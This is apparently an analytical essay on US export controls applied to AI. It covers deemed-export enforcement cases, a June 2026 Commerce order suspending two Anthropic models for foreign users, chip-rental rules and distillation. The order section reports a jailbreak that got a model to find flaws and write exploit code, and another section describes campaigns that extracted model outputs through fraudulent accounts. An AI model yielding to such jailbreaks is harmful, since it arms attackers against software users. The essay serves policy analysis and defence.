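In the Suntek Microwave case, the technology did go abroad. Suntek, a small California company, trained Chinese nationals on its staff to make a controlled type of amplifier without the licences it needed, and it also shipped amplifiers to a company in China. It pleaded guilty and paid a criminal fine of $339,000, and its former president went to prison for about a year. The deemed export was one part of a larger transfer. Checking employees' nationality would have done little good, since the people running the company were breaking the law.

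The same difficulty appears in a case that the Bureau of Industry and Security lists among its recent successes. A programme administrator at a NASA contractor secretly supplied aeronautics software to Beihang University in China, which is on a US blacklist.

### Shared servers and remote control

In two recent cases, people accessed technical data over a network. Both cases fall at least partly under the arms-export rules and are closer to the problem of model weights than the older settlements are.

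Boeing agreed to pay $51 million in February 2024 to settle State Department allegations of 199 violations. Some of these involved an ordinary company system that stored technical data. Between 2013 and 2017, three employees at Boeing sites in China, all ordinary users of the system, downloaded controlled files from it 25 times. Boeing disclosed the violations itself.

A location-based rule and an access-based rule would both have prohibited those downloads, since Chinese employees were taking files to China. The failure was in how the system's permissions were set. There were twenty-five downloads over several years, so employees were probably taking files they needed and the system let them download, rather than carrying out an organized theft.

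The second case is more troubling for enforcing location by technical means. Yuksel Senbol ran a Florida company that won contracts to supply parts to the US military. According to the Justice Department, Senbol let a partner in Turkey use remote-access software to control a computer in the United States. Security rules limited drawings of the parts to computers inside the country, and this computer met that requirement. The partners then had the parts made in Turkey and passed them off as American. Senbol received 15 months in prison in October 2024, with restitution of $296,781, according to the 2025 annual report. Most of the counts were for fraud and money laundering rather than export violations.

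Checking where a device is therefore does not show where the person using it is. An access-based rule would not necessarily have stopped this either, because Senbol had permission to see the drawings and let someone else use that access. To catch that, a company has to look at what happens during a session, for example by blocking remote-control software on any machine that can open sensitive files.

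Other violations occur when staff travel. The defence company RTX voluntarily disclosed 750 alleged violations of the arms-export rules and agreed in August 2024 to pay $200 million over them. The alleged violations included trips on which employees with valid accounts took laptops containing controlled data to countries such as Russia and Iran, while the servers stayed in place.

### What the auditors found

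The auditors who reported to Congress in 2002 were less worried about the licences than about how Commerce looked for unlicensed releases. Commerce had searched thousands of visa applications from people abroad for possible cases and sent 160 leads to its field offices, but it had no system for finding out what became of those leads. It also did not search applications from foreigners already in the country who were changing their immigration status, although they could be starting the same kinds of job.

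The auditors found that Commerce attached security conditions to almost every licence but that its staff did not regularly visit companies to check compliance. Officials blamed competing priorities and a lack of resources, and said that some conditions were hard to enforce. When the same audit office reviewed the subject again in 2011, it still called for better use of immigration data.

Commerce's inspector general raised a different problem in 2004. BIS goes by a person's most recent nationality, so someone from a hostile country may no longer need a licence after becoming a citizen of a friendlier one. The inspector general recommended using country of birth instead. BIS asked for public comments on possible changes, according to its *Annual Report for Fiscal Year 2005*. Universities and companies objected strongly, and BIS dropped the idea in 2006.

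Basing the restriction on country of birth would close one loophole but would also be quite unfair. Country of birth can't change, so someone who left Iran at age two would be restricted for life.

BIS then appointed a Deemed Export Advisory Committee, chaired by Norman Augustine, a former head of the defence company Lockheed Martin. In December 2007 the committee concluded that the rule no longer served its purpose and that the government should replace it. It wanted a shorter list of controlled technologies, which outside experts would review every year, and simpler treatment for organisations that had earned official trust. It also wanted officials to judge a person's ties by considering their birthplace, past residence, citizenship and the nature of their past activities together.

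That last proposal seems right in principle, and BIS's 2025 conditions for storing weights abroad also consider past employers. But while officials could make such a judgement for 1,500 applicants a year, they would need a much larger staff to do it for everyone at every technology company. BIS kept its existing test. The State Department's test for arms is stricter. It counts a release as an export to every country where the person has ever held citizenship or holds permanent residency.

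None of the cases shows that either version of the test identifies dangerous people. In the four company settlements, the employee's nationality made the release illegal, but BIS did not have to show that the employee was disloyal. Testing whether nationality predicts theft would require comparing foreign and American staff with similar access, and the record covers only releases to foreigners.

### Why so few penalties

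Of the nine cases (Ingersoll, Maxim, Intevac, Microwave Engineering, Roth, Suntek, Boeing, Senbol and RTX), at least three became known because the company reported itself, including the two with the largest penalties. Self-disclosure brings a lower fine, and since 2023 BIS has treated a deliberate decision not to disclose a significant violation as an aggravating factor. The cases therefore probably over-represent companies with lawyers and a compliance department, because a company that has never considered the rule would not know it had anything to disclose.

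The authorities have few ways to detect unlicensed deemed exports. BIS's 2025 report lists 705 detentions of goods, 232 seizures and 1,840 checks on buyers and users, with nearly all of the checks made after shipment. These methods suit physical shipments, but when a Russian engineer opens a controlled drawing in California, nothing passes through customs and there is no foreign warehouse to visit. BIS did not describe any of the administrative cases it listed from November 2024 to September 2025 as a release of technology to foreign staff in the United States. Most concerned goods or aircraft, or followed a criminal conviction.

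There may be few penalties because there are few violations. Large companies know the rule, the visa form includes a question about it, and employers who need licences nearly always get them, so there is little reason to cheat. Many releases also need no licence.

Violations may instead be common and almost never found. The number of penalties is roughly the number of violations multiplied by the chance that any one of them leads to a penalty. One penalty a year could mean two violations with a one-in-two chance, or a thousand with a one-in-a-thousand chance, and the public figures are consistent with either. I would not put much weight on the view that violations are rare, given how many of the known cases depended on a confession and how little inspection the auditors found, but the evidence doesn't establish that they are common either.

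BIS could narrow the range by inspecting a random sample of companies that employ many foreign engineers, including companies that have never applied for a licence. Inspections would be easier for weights than they were for drawings, because a server can record every account that opens a file. But such records may not stop a leak in time, as the downloads from Boeing's store of technical data went on for years. Fining a company after an inspector finds the log entry does not recover the file.

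## The June 2026 order barring foreign nationals from two Anthropic models

In June 2026 the US Commerce Department used the legal idea behind deemed-export licences to cut foreign nationals off from a commercial AI service in a single evening. Such a licence normally concerns one named employee and takes weeks to obtain. The restriction lasted 18 days and is the US government's only attempt to control a frontier model by the nationality of its users.

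### From release to recall and back

Anthropic released Fable 5 to the public on 9 June, with safeguards against hacking and other misuse. According to Greenberg Traurig's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* (2026), Mythos 5 is the same underlying model with some of those safeguards lifted. Anthropic had given Mythos 5 only to a limited group.

At 5:21 pm Eastern time on Friday 12 June, Anthropic received a letter from the Commerce Secretary, Howard Lutnick. His main demand was that Anthropic obtain a licence before any export or transfer of either model "to any destination worldwide or to any 'foreign person' wherever located", according to Bloomberg's account in News Times' *Lutnick's letter to Anthropic warned of curbs on top AI models* (2026). The demand included deemed exports, so it covered foreign staff at Anthropic's own offices in the United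 States. Lutnick also threatened criminal and civil penalties.

Commerce gave Anthropic 90 minutes to comply, according to HSF Kramer. The company disabled both models for every customer that evening and left its other models running.

Two weeks of talks followed. On 26 June Lutnick sent a second letter, which Semafor's *US releases powerful Anthropic model Mythos to some US companies* (2026) quotes. The letter lifted the licence requirement on Mythos 5 for more than 100 US companies and government agencies listed in an annex, for their foreign employees, and for Anthropic's own foreign employees. It did not mention Fable 5, probably because Commerce was negotiating one model at a time, so the original requirement still applied to that model. Read literally, this meant that a foreign engineer at Anthropic could use Mythos 5 but not Fable 5, which had more safeguards.

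Lutnick withdrew the remaining controls on 30 June, and Anthropic began restoring Fable 5 worldwide the next day, as Bove reported in *Anthropic's AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff* (2026). In return, Anthropic promised to look for and fix security risks, to work with the government on standards for present and future releases, and to report malicious activity. Spencer Fane's *Ceasefire, Not Peace Treaty* (2026) points out that Commerce kept the right to reimpose the controls if circumstances changed or Anthropic broke its promises, and set no criteria for deciding either. The firm had represented a customer that sued over the order, so it isn't neutral, but Commerce's letter does reserve that right.

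### How dangerous was the bypass?

The first letter gave its reason only in legal terms. Officials feared that military-intelligence users in China, Russia or other countries of concern would get hold of the models, according to *US saw risk of Anthropic models being diverted to foreign military intelligence* (2026), a Reuters report in the Miami Herald.

A jailbreak, a way of prompting a model that gets round its safeguards, apparently led to the letter. Researchers at Amazon, which invests in Anthropic and supplies it with computing power, had reportedly got Fable 5 to find software flaws and write code showing how to exploit them. David Sacks, a former White House AI adviser, said this enabled the "operability of a cyber weapon". According to Sacks, whose account Rozenshtein describes in *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI* (2026), the administration asked Anthropic to fix the problem or withdraw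 the model, and used export controls only after the company refused.

Anthropic described a much smaller problem in its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026). It said the government had given it only verbal evidence of a narrow jailbreak, which amounted to asking the model to read some code and fix the flaws. According to the company, the flaws the model found were minor and already known, and other public models, including OpenAI's GPT-5.5, could find them without any bypass. Anthropic added that no developer can currently make a model impossible to jailbreak, so a general standard of recalling models over narrow jailbreaks would stop nearly all new releases.

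More than 80 cybersecurity executives and experts signed a letter supporting the company within two days. Their support deserves some weight because they defend systems against this kind of attack, though many also wanted to keep using the model.

Anthropic's argument about this particular jailbreak seems stronger than the government's. An export control is useful only if it denies an adversary something, and the order left GPT-5.5 available everywhere. The government has not published evidence that Fable 5 gave attackers more help than its rivals did. But officials could reasonably worry about the next jailbreak. Only Fable 5's safeguards kept the public from using the abilities of Mythos 5, which Anthropic had judged unsuitable for general release, and someone had just shown that some of those safeguards could fail.

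Anthropic was already in a dispute with the administration. It had refused to let the military use its models for domestic surveillance and fully autonomous weapons, and the administration had put the company on a national security blacklist. Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic "Export Controls Directive"* (2026) noted speculation that the government was singling Anthropic out. The government issued no similar order against other developers, which fits that suspicion. But on 26 June OpenAI limited the release of its next model, GPT-5.6, to a small group of partners at the government's request, so officials were not worried about Anthropic alone.

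Under Secretary Jeffrey Kessler, who runs BIS, defended the order before a House committee in July. S&P Global (2026) reported that Kessler would not say whether Amazon's chief executive had raised the alarm, but said that the order "wasn't based on a phone call" and rested on an evaluation of the risks of disseminating the model. When members asked whether BIS had done the evaluation itself, Kessler pointed to another part of the department, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation.

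Kessler also confirmed that no interagency review had taken place and said "is-informed" letters do not require one. The State, Defense and Energy departments therefore had no formal say in an order that cut off every foreign user of two models, although they have one when a single engineer needs a deemed-export licence. Speed is the usual justification for such letters, and may have been a good one here if officials thought an attack was close. It is harder to see why the other departments could not have reviewed the order in the following two weeks.

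### Misuse of a service and theft of weights

The government's public statements all concerned what a foreign user might get from a model running on Anthropic's servers. No official claimed that anyone had stolen the weights or tried to, so the episode provides limited evidence about how to protect them.

Anthropic responded by training a new classifier to screen requests and answers, and reported that it blocked the jailbreak in more than 99% of cases. The Center for AI Standards and Innovation tested the safeguards and called them "extraordinarily strong". Commerce then lifted the controls. As far as anyone has disclosed, Anthropic did not have to change who could reach the weights, how much data could leave its servers, or how many people had to approve a transfer. A filter is a sensible answer to misuse of a service, but it does not protect against theft, because a thief can run stolen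 weights without it.

The order's wording was broad enough to cover weights too. From 12 June, a foreign engineer who could open the files would have needed a licence, while an American engineer with the same permissions would not. Nobody has published how many people in each group could access the weights. There is no way to tell whether the restriction on foreign staff made theft less likely, because there was no known theft before, during or after the order.

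One of the government's reported concerns fit an access-based rule quite well. According to Semafor, US officials worried that Anthropic had given Mythos to a partner too close to China, reportedly a South Korean telecommunications company. A licence requirement for that company would have addressed this concern, and BIS has often used is-informed letters to restrict sales to particular buyers.

### The two legal grounds

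The letter relied on two provisions. One is section 4817(b)(1) of the Export Control Reform Act of 2018, which lets the Commerce Department place interim controls on emerging technologies that are essential to national security. An export-control expert told Reuters that the department had never used this power.

The Act expressly allows interim controls in the form of a notice to one person, which helps Commerce, but it ties them to technologies that the government has identified through a separate process. In a June letter, four members of the House, two from each party, asked whether Commerce had gone through the interagency and public-notice steps before treating the models as an emerging technology (Office of Rep. Liccardo, *Recent Application of Export Administration Regulations*, 2026). Kessler's later testimony does not really answer their question, because it was about is-informed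 letters in general and they had asked how the technology was identified.

The other ground is section 744.22(b) of the EAR, which allows is-informed letters when there is an unacceptable risk that an item will reach a military-intelligence user, roughly the intelligence arm of a listed country's armed forces. The list includes China, Russia and Venezuela but not Canada or Britain, whose nationals the order also covered. Mayer Brown accepted that the models' reported hacking abilities gave the fear of foreign military intelligence some factual basis, but found no precedent for using this section to require licences for every foreign person in the world.

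A ban on all foreigners makes evasion somewhat harder than a ban on Chinese users alone, but it also excludes an enormous number of people who pose no threat. The best defence of the wider scope is that a Chinese intelligence unit could easily evade the narrower ban by opening an account through a front company in Toronto. However, the same unit could evade the wider ban by using a front company in Delaware or paying an American for a login.

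### Treating a model as the item and its use as the export

One of two new claims that lawyers saw in the letter was that the model itself is the controlled item. The 2025 rule had controlled weights, but the June letter named the "Claude Mythos 5 Model" and the "Claude Fable 5 Model". Technology has to be necessary for making or using some item, and Mayer Brown observed that the letter did not identify such an item.

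The second claim was that letting someone use a model over the internet counts as exporting it. BIS had taken the opposite view of hosted software in its cloud advisory opinions. In January 2026 the House of Representatives passed the Remote Access Security Act, which would give BIS authority over remote access to controlled items. Mayer Brown read the bill as a sign that BIS does not yet have that authority. The bill is decent evidence of this but not proof, since legislators sometimes pass a bill to confirm a power an agency arguably already has.

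Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* argues that because Fable users receive only answers, Commerce would have to explain how the technology was released to them. Commerce might point to distillation, in which a rival sends a model huge numbers of questions and trains its own model on the answers. The essay compares this to ordinary software. The EAR exclude object code from the deemed-export rule even though a skilled person can sometimes work back from it to the source code, so the possibility of laborious extraction has not been enough to make something a release. This seems right as a reading of the rules, although it doesn't settle how much a rival can learn by distillation.

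The essay also raises the defence that Fable 5 was published software, which the EAR exclude, because Anthropic had made it available to the general public. This defence looks weaker, since the public could use the model but never received a copy of it.

Rozenshtein, a law professor more sympathetic to the government than most, thought its authority was at least plausible and that export law fit the weights best, because they are the technology itself. But a control on weights alone would not have applied to ordinary users, who never receive them, only to the company's foreign employees. The most legally defensible version of the order would therefore have restricted engineers whom nobody had accused of anything and missed the foreign hackers officials were worried about.

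### The lawsuit

No court has ruled on the order. Legion LegalTech, a San Jose company that makes drafting and case-management software for lawyers, sued the government in Washington on 23 June. The company had built its product on Anthropic's models, and some of its developers were Canadians working from Canada. The Next Web's *Legion LegalTech sues US over Anthropic Fable 5 and Mythos 5 shutdown* (2026) quotes the company's claim that the harm was "immediate, irreparable, and existential".

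Legion argued that Commerce had exceeded its powers under the Export Control Reform Act. It also argued that the models are informational materials, which Congress has protected from some economic sanctions. It asked the court to cancel the order and planned to seek an injunction in the meantime.

Legion dropped the case after Commerce lifted the controls, according to Spencer Fane's *Diana Lyn Curtis Shutzer Comments on AI Export Controls in Law360*. Anthropic negotiated instead of challenging the order in court. That was understandable because its newest products were offline, and it worked quickly, but it left Commerce free to make the same legal claims again. Kessler told the House committee that companies now know BIS has "tools at our disposal" if they do not follow the path in the June executive order on AI.

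That executive order, signed on 2 June, set up a voluntary scheme in which developers can show the government a model up to 30 days before release, and it expressly imposed no licensing requirement. A person close to Anthropic told Reuters that the company had tested Fable 5 with the government before release and received its approval. If so, that cooperation did not protect the company from the order barring foreign nationals, which came three days after the release.

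### Why Anthropic could not sort its users

Under the foreign-person test, a British engineer in Texas on a work visa is a foreign person, but a British colleague at the next desk who is a permanent resident is not. Anthropic could not distinguish between them by billing address or connection location. It could probably have blocked most connections from abroad at short notice, but the engineer on the visa would still have had access, and Americans travelling abroad would have lost it.

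Business customers make the problem much harder. A company may connect one account to its internal tools, and hundreds of employees may then use the model without logging in to Anthropic. Greenberg Traurig noted the same difficulty with autonomous agents and with any system that automatically routes requests to the model. Anthropic would have had to rely on each business to know the immigration status of its staff, and perhaps of its own customers.

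Sorting users by nationality would still be possible with more time, since banks already check the identity of everyone who opens an account. HSF Kramer reported that Anthropic changed its privacy policy during the shutdown to allow it to collect data on citizenship and nationality, presumably to prepare for a longer restriction. The burden would be considerable, because Anthropic put the number of people with access to the model in the hundreds of millions, and many of them would have had to submit a passport or residence card to use it. Even then, a verified American could share a login with someone abroad, as happened with the computer in the Senbol case.

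The exemption of 26 June listed approved organisations, which could give access to their staff, including foreigners, without Anthropic having to check anyone's nationality. Customers therefore never used either model under a nationality test. For the first two weeks no customer had access, and for the next four days access depended on the employer. The episode is good evidence that a company cannot impose a nationality rule on a mass service in 90 minutes. It provides little evidence about how such a rule would work if a company had a year to prepare, or if the rule covered only a few hundred people with access to weights, whose immigration status their employer already knows.

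### Foreign staff and allied users

Many of Anthropic's employees are foreign nationals, as Albergotti noted in *US limits use of Anthropic AI models Fable 5 and Mythos* (2026). They lost access to models that some of them had presumably helped build. NDTV, relaying the New York Times, reported that managers gave staff several different explanations and that one employee asked whether anyone knew "what to believe".

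Rozenshtein warned that restricting foreign staff could shut out the researchers needed to fix the problem. Anthropic produced its new classifier within 18 days, so the restriction did not prevent a fix, but people outside the company don't know whether it delayed one. Commerce exempted Anthropic's foreign employees in its first concession, before it restored public access, which suggests that officials did not see them as the main danger.

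The order also locked out the UK's AI Security Institute, a government body that tests frontier models. The institute had helped test Fable 5's safeguards before the release and was evaluating the models when it lost access. Because the order was a response to a suspected weakness in those safeguards, the institute was an odd group to exclude. *Gatekeeping the Frontier*, from the British defence think tank RUSI, argued that losing a model overnight would push allied countries to build their own or rely more on openly published ones. Some of that work had started before June, so the order did not cause all of it.

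Just Security cites a report by The Information that administration officials had floated barring foreign employees at US labs from frontier models before the June executive order, and that industry objections kept the idea out of the order. The State of AI's *The AI Industry's Worst Fear Just Came True at Anthropic* (2026) cites the same outlet on OpenAI's chief strategy officer, Jason Kwon, who reportedly told staff that the company had argued forcefully to the government that it needed to hire the best people from anywhere.

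These accounts of private discussions are second-hand, and no draft text has become public. They show that AI companies took the possibility seriously, but not how close officials came to adopting it. Some later proposals called for vetting staff by what they can access instead of excluding them by nationality. The letter of 30 June covered only Mythos 5 and Fable 5, so it gave no assurance to foreign staff working on later models.

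## Remote customers: rented chips and copied model behaviour

The June order applied one rule to customers and staff, although they can do very different kinds of damage. Customers rent computing power or send questions to a model without receiving its weights, and the company serving them may know little about who they are. The United States has more experience with remote customers of chips than of models, and its chip controls at first depended mostly on where the chips were shipped.

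### Renting chips instead of buying them

By 2026 a Chinese company needed a US licence to buy advanced chips, even for a data centre outside China. ByteDance, the Chinese owner of TikTok, could not buy Nvidia's B200 chips through a subsidiary in Singapore without one, but it could rent them from somebody else. The law firm Wiley explains in *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026) that BIS treated computing power as a service. US controls therefore did not stop a data centre in a third country from letting Chinese customers use chips that nobody could ship to them without a licence.

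Morales (2026), in *China's ByteDance gained access to over 2,000 Nvidia B200 chips*, reported that Nscale, a British data centre company that filed for a US stock market listing, supplied the chips from Norway to Spring, a ByteDance subsidiary in Singapore. Spring accounted for 73% of Nscale's revenue in 2025, but Nscale's filings did not mention ByteDance directly. Someone who checked only the chips' location in Norway and the customer's address in Singapore would have missed the Chinese parent company.

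The Wall Street Journal described a similar arrangement in Indonesia in November 2025. Indosat, a local telecoms company, had bought 32 Nvidia racks with about 2,300 Blackwell chips, the generation that includes the B200, for use by the Shanghai start-up INF Tech.

There was a reasonable case for allowing such rentals. Rental income keeps foreign data centres buying American hardware. The operator can also cut off a tenant, which Nvidia cannot do to the owner of a chip, although this achieves little once the tenant has trained its model.

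Nvidia reportedly set its own limit in late 2026, telling overseas cloud partners that at least 51% of their business had to come from outside China (Downing, 2026, *Nvidia cracks down on overseas cloud AI GPU rentals for China*). *Nvidia targets China's AI workarounds by imposing strict limits* (Udinmwen, 2026) described this as a share of revenue. Nscale would have failed that test in 2025. A much larger cloud company could pass it while renting thousands of chips to Chinese customers, so the quota limits a partner's dependence on China more than it limits China's computing power.

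### Megaspeed and Nvidia

The largest known case concerns Megaspeed, a Singapore cloud company that Alice Huang once controlled. Reuters reviewed 110 internal contract approvals from 2024 and 2025, covering about $13.3 billion in Nvidia hardware contracts. According to Stanciuc (2026), in *Megaspeed records hit $13.3bn as Nvidia says its ‘policy is to comply’*, the main entries show that Apex, a Singapore subsidiary of the Chinese technology company Alibaba, agreed in March 2025 to refundable deposits of $2.12 billion for 615 computing modules and $1.52 billion for 440 Blackwell systems. Both entries amended a deal to supply computing power until March 2028.

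The $13.3 billion includes deposits, amendments and overlapping deals, so it does not measure sales. The Straits Times' *Megaspeed's US$13b in AI computing deals* (2026) notes that about $300 million was for agreements between Megaspeed's own subsidiaries. Reuters could not establish which deals went ahead or whether anyone obtained the licences the deals might have needed. The records do not show that hardware reached China or that Chinese companies used it remotely.

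McQue (2026), in *U.S. tightens controls on remote access to AI technology amid Nvidia fallout*, reported that Megaspeed was suspected of selling Chinese companies remote access to chips. Before November 2026, that was not generally a breach of US export controls in itself. A separate suspicion is that Nvidia's best chips physically went to China, which would be a breach without a licence. Only the remote-access suspicion would support a case for access-based rules, because smuggling already violates location-based rules.

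The US government has not shown in court that either happened. In a joint statement on 16 November, the Department of Commerce and Department of Justice (2026) said that Commerce had opened an investigation in 2024 and that Justice now led a criminal one. The statement announced no charges against Megaspeed and referred to criminal conduct that "may have occurred". On 23 November the government put Megaspeed and Apex on its trade blacklist, an administrative step that requires no conviction. Alibaba has denied that Apex diverted chips. According to The Straits Times' *US releases details of Megaspeed probe, says investigation began in 2024* (2026), Singapore's police found no offence but warned Alice Huang and barred her from returning, and investigations continue.

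The attorney general, Todd Blanche, said on television on 6 December that the Justice Department had no evidence of a crime by Nvidia or its co-founder Jensen Huang. He added that the department had investigations involving the company because of "who they are" and the companies they deal with (Stanciuc, 2026, *Blanche says DOJ probes Nvidia ‘because of who they are’, not crimes*). On the same programme, the chair of the House China committee called Huang's testimony "not credible", a judgement that has no legal effect.

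The government's handling of the case is also in dispute. According to Stanciuc (2026), in *Commerce halted its Megaspeed probe after Nvidia’s lawyer stepped in*, the New York Times reported that Commerce had halted its inquiry after a lawyer for Nvidia intervened. A week later, Commerce and Justice gave a different account, saying that Commerce asked Nvidia for its sales records in May 2025 and that Nvidia stopped selling to Megaspeed in June. BIS agents visited Megaspeed with Singaporean police the same month, before Justice took the lead. Both accounts could be partly true, since Commerce may have stopped its own work and passed the case to Justice.

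### The January 2026 list of remote users

BIS began asking about remote customers in a January 2026 rule that otherwise loosened the controls. BIS would consider each application to export chips such as Nvidia's H200 to China and Macau on its merits, rather than presume that it would refuse. Shipments of a product to China and Macau could not exceed half of what American customers had received, and an independent US laboratory had to test the chips before they left (Federal Register, 2026).

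BIS also asked who would use the chips, as well as where they would be. The applicant had to list remote users in China, Russia, Iran and five other places, and any elsewhere whose ultimate parent company was based in one of them. The buyer had to check its customers' identities and keep out any who were unauthorised.

These checks depended heavily on the Chinese data centre that bought the chips. An application lists the customers the operator expects, but the operator can take on others the following month. BIS would have to rely on the operator's own records or an inspection in China to learn about them.

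Under the rule, a Chinese company could get a case-by-case review for H200 chips going to Shanghai, but BIS kept its presumption of refusal if the same company wanted them for a data centre in Norway. This difference is hard to justify on security grounds, because US officials could probably inspect the Norwegian site much more easily.

### Section 744.24

The Remote Access Security Act would deal with the problem more directly. The House passed it by 369 votes to 22, but it still needed Senate approval. In November BIS instead issued a rule under its existing power over chip exports. The rule took effect on 19 November. According to the BIS press release, the Treasury and the National Security Council directed and wrote it.

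The new section 744.24 of the EAR requires a licence to send advanced chips to a data centre, or to transfer them within a foreign country, if the person doing so knows that the data centre will supply a large amount of computing power to companies based in China, Macau or another arms-embargoed country, or to companies whose ultimate parent is based there. The section does not make renting out a chip an export. BIS will consider each licence application on its merits.

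Under this test, Spring counts as Chinese because ByteDance is its parent, even though Spring is in Singapore and the chips are in Norway. The test covers Alibaba's American staff in Seattle when they rent chips for Alibaba, but not a Chinese citizen who runs an independent start-up in Toronto. It is a better guide than an employee's passport to who will own the resulting model. It works less well against a front company with hidden owners or a business that really moves its headquarters.

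The threshold is 12 million units of total processing performance, or TPP. To get a chip's TPP, BIS multiplies its speed in trillions of operations per second by the number of bits in each operation, and uses the highest result. A B200 can perform about 4,500 trillion eight-bit operations per second, so its TPP is about 36,000. Dividing 12 million by that gives 333 chips. The same calculation with Nvidia's published speeds gives these figures:

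| Chip | Approximate TPP | Chips needed to reach 12 million |
|---|---|---|
| H200 | 15,800 | 760 |
| B200 | 36,000 | 333 |
| GB300 | 60,000 | 200 |

Nvidia sells the GB300 in racks of 72, so three racks exceed the threshold. Its newer Rubin chips are several times faster at low precision, so one rack may come close to it. ByteDance's 2,000 chips in Norway total about 72 million TPP, six times the threshold. Another Megaspeed agreement with Apex, worth $1.1 billion, was for 44,820 petaflops of extra capacity. Companies count petaflops at different precisions, but on any usual count this would be at least seven times the threshold.

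A company could try to stay under the limit by dividing its chips between buildings. BIS therefore adds up the computing power across "linked data centers", which Morrison Foerster describes as sites networked to share resources, balance workloads and replicate data as a unified whole. Two linked sites that each rent 200 B200s to Alibaba would together exceed the limit. The rule's effect is less clear if Alibaba rents 300 chips from each of ten unrelated operators. Each operator would be under the limit and might not know about the others, although training one model across ten distant sites would be slow and difficult.

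The rule also covers later changes of use. If a data centre in Malaysia buys chips for local banks and later starts renting large numbers of them to a Chinese company, the data centre's owner or operator then needs a licence. This is better than checking customers only once, before shipment, but somebody still has to notice the change.

Data centres that were already supplying Chinese companies above the threshold have 90 days, until 17 February 2027, to get a licence. If they carry on without one, they "face future export restrictions". The wording is probably loose because the chips had already arrived and the customers had not changed, so there was no new shipment to license. BIS can still threaten to restrict the operator's next order. Morrison Foerster calls some of the rule's statements about the legality of earlier deployments contestable. Companies can comment on the rule until 19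 January.

BIS exempted commercial recommender systems, such as those that choose videos for social media users. This could matter a lot to ByteDance, whose main business depends on them. The same chips can recommend videos during the day and train a language model at night. A BIS official inspecting the building would see no difference, so the exemption depends on what the operator can learn about its customer's work.

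Location still matters in two ways. First, the rule's separate licence requirement for Malaysia and four other countries applies whoever the final customer is. An American cloud company in Malaysia can use the exemption for US-headquartered companies, but a local competitor needs a licence. Both need one if they plan to supply a Chinese company above the threshold. Second, BIS has threatened import restrictions and other measures against countries that tolerate evasion, because it needs their help to inspect buildings.

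Section 744.24 applies to exports and to transfers within foreign countries, so it does not seem to cover chips that never leave the United States. A ByteDance subsidiary that rents 2,000 chips in Virginia would get the same computing power as it gets in Norway without triggering this licence requirement. The Remote Access Security Act could close that gap because it covers remote use of a controlled item rather than its shipment.

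### What the threshold allows

The threshold does much more to stop a company from training a frontier model than from running one. At 12 million TPP, a cluster can perform at most 1.5 × 10¹⁸ eight-bit operations per second. If it achieves 40% of that, it would need more than five years to perform the 10²⁶ operations that BIS used as its cutoff for controlling weights in 2025. To train a competitive model from scratch, a Chinese company would need far more chips.

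Someone with stolen weights needs far fewer chips. A model with a trillion weights takes up about a terabyte at one byte per weight. A server with eight B200s has enough memory to hold it, and a customer could rent about 40 of these servers without reaching the threshold. Section 744.24 might limit how many people a thief could serve, but it would not prevent the thief from using the model for hacking or studying how it works. Limits on rented chips are therefore no substitute for protecting the weights.

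### Learning from a model's answers

A rival can also gain from a model through distillation, without taking the weights or renting the servers that hold them. The rival collects the model's answers and trains its own model on them until it tends to give similar answers. The new model's weights differ from the original's, and its architecture can differ too.

DeepSeek, a Chinese developer, demonstrated this in January 2025 with its own R1 model. It trained smaller open models on about 800,000 examples prepared with R1. One of them, with 32 billion weights, solved 72.6% of the problems in a difficult American mathematics contest. The same base model scored 47% when trained by trial and error without R1's examples. However, DeepSeek had R1's full written reasoning. Many American developers hide or summarise their models' reasoning, so a rival would get less from them.

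In February 2026, Anthropic published the most detailed figures on unauthorised distillation. It accused three Chinese developers of using about 24,000 fraudulent accounts for more than 16 million exchanges with its Claude models. It attributed over 13 million of these to MiniMax, over 3.4 million to Moonshot AI and over 150,000 to DeepSeek. The same month, Google reported a campaign that used more than 100,000 prompts to try to extract the reasoning of its Gemini models. In a memo to a House committee, OpenAI also accused DeepSeek of distillation.

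These companies are accusing competitors, and outsiders can't inspect the account records. Still, only the companies can see the traffic, and Anthropic's claims are specific. They are better evidence of how much the rivals tried to collect than of how much they gained, because nobody has published a comparison of the rivals' models with and without this data.

Anthropic's terms already excluded the companies it accused. It did not offer Claude in China, and since September 2025 it had also barred companies with majority owners in China, wherever they operated. This ban resembles the headquarters test in section 744.24, but fraudulent accounts got round it. The 16 million exchanges average about 670 per account, which is not unusual for a business user. Anthropic said that one network of resellers ran more than 20,000 accounts at once and mixed these requests with ordinary customers' traffic.

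Security measures for weights would not have helped. If the average answer was 1,000 tokens long, the 16 million answers would come to roughly 64 gigabytes of text, or less than three megabytes per account. The weights of a trillion-parameter model can take up two terabytes. A cap on outgoing data might catch someone copying that file, but the company would have no reason to block answers it was selling. Encrypting the weights, requiring two people to approve a transfer, or moving the server to another country would have made no difference either.

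The chip threshold would do little to stop distillation. Those 16 million answers would contain about 16 billion tokens. By the same arithmetic, a cluster at the threshold could train on them once in about two days, even if the rival's model used a trillion weights for every token. The rival would still need a good model to start with, and the chip controls have more effect on training that model.

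A developer can make distillation harder by checking who owns its business customers, looking for accounts that behave alike, limiting queries and hiding the model's reasoning. Each measure has drawbacks for honest customers. Hiding the reasoning, for example, makes answers harder to check. A determined rival will probably still get some useful data as long as the model is on sale to the public.

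Distillation is still a poor substitute for theft. The rival learns mainly from the answers it thought to request, and its copy can be worse than the original even on those subjects. A thief with the weights gets all of the model's abilities, including those that the developer's safeguards keep from customers. So the weights are still worth guarding, although even perfect security will not preserve the developer's whole lead over its rivals.

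### Customers and employees

The rental cases are good evidence that a server's location is a weak indicator of who benefits from it. The same is true when staff in another country can copy the weights stored there.

The headquarters test works much less well for employees than for customers. It works for customers because a subsidiary usually acts for its parent, and the parent will own any model the subsidiary trains. An employee who steals weights, however, is acting against the employer, and the test would pass everyone on an American developer's payroll, including anyone stealing weights.

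A developer also knows more about its employees than about its customers. Anthropic had to find 24,000 fraudulent accounts among a huge number of real ones, but a developer creates its employees' accounts and can decide which ones may access the weights. The difficulty of checking customers is therefore a weak argument against checking a few hundred engineers.

But a company has less time to catch an employee. Distillation takes many queries, and Anthropic said it detected MiniMax's campaign while it was still under way. Closing the accounts then denied MiniMax any further answers. An engineer with standing access may need only one transfer to steal the weights. Monitoring that works fairly well for customers would be too slow for these employees, so the company needs to approve or block the transfer before it happens.

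## Cases of theft and misuse by insiders

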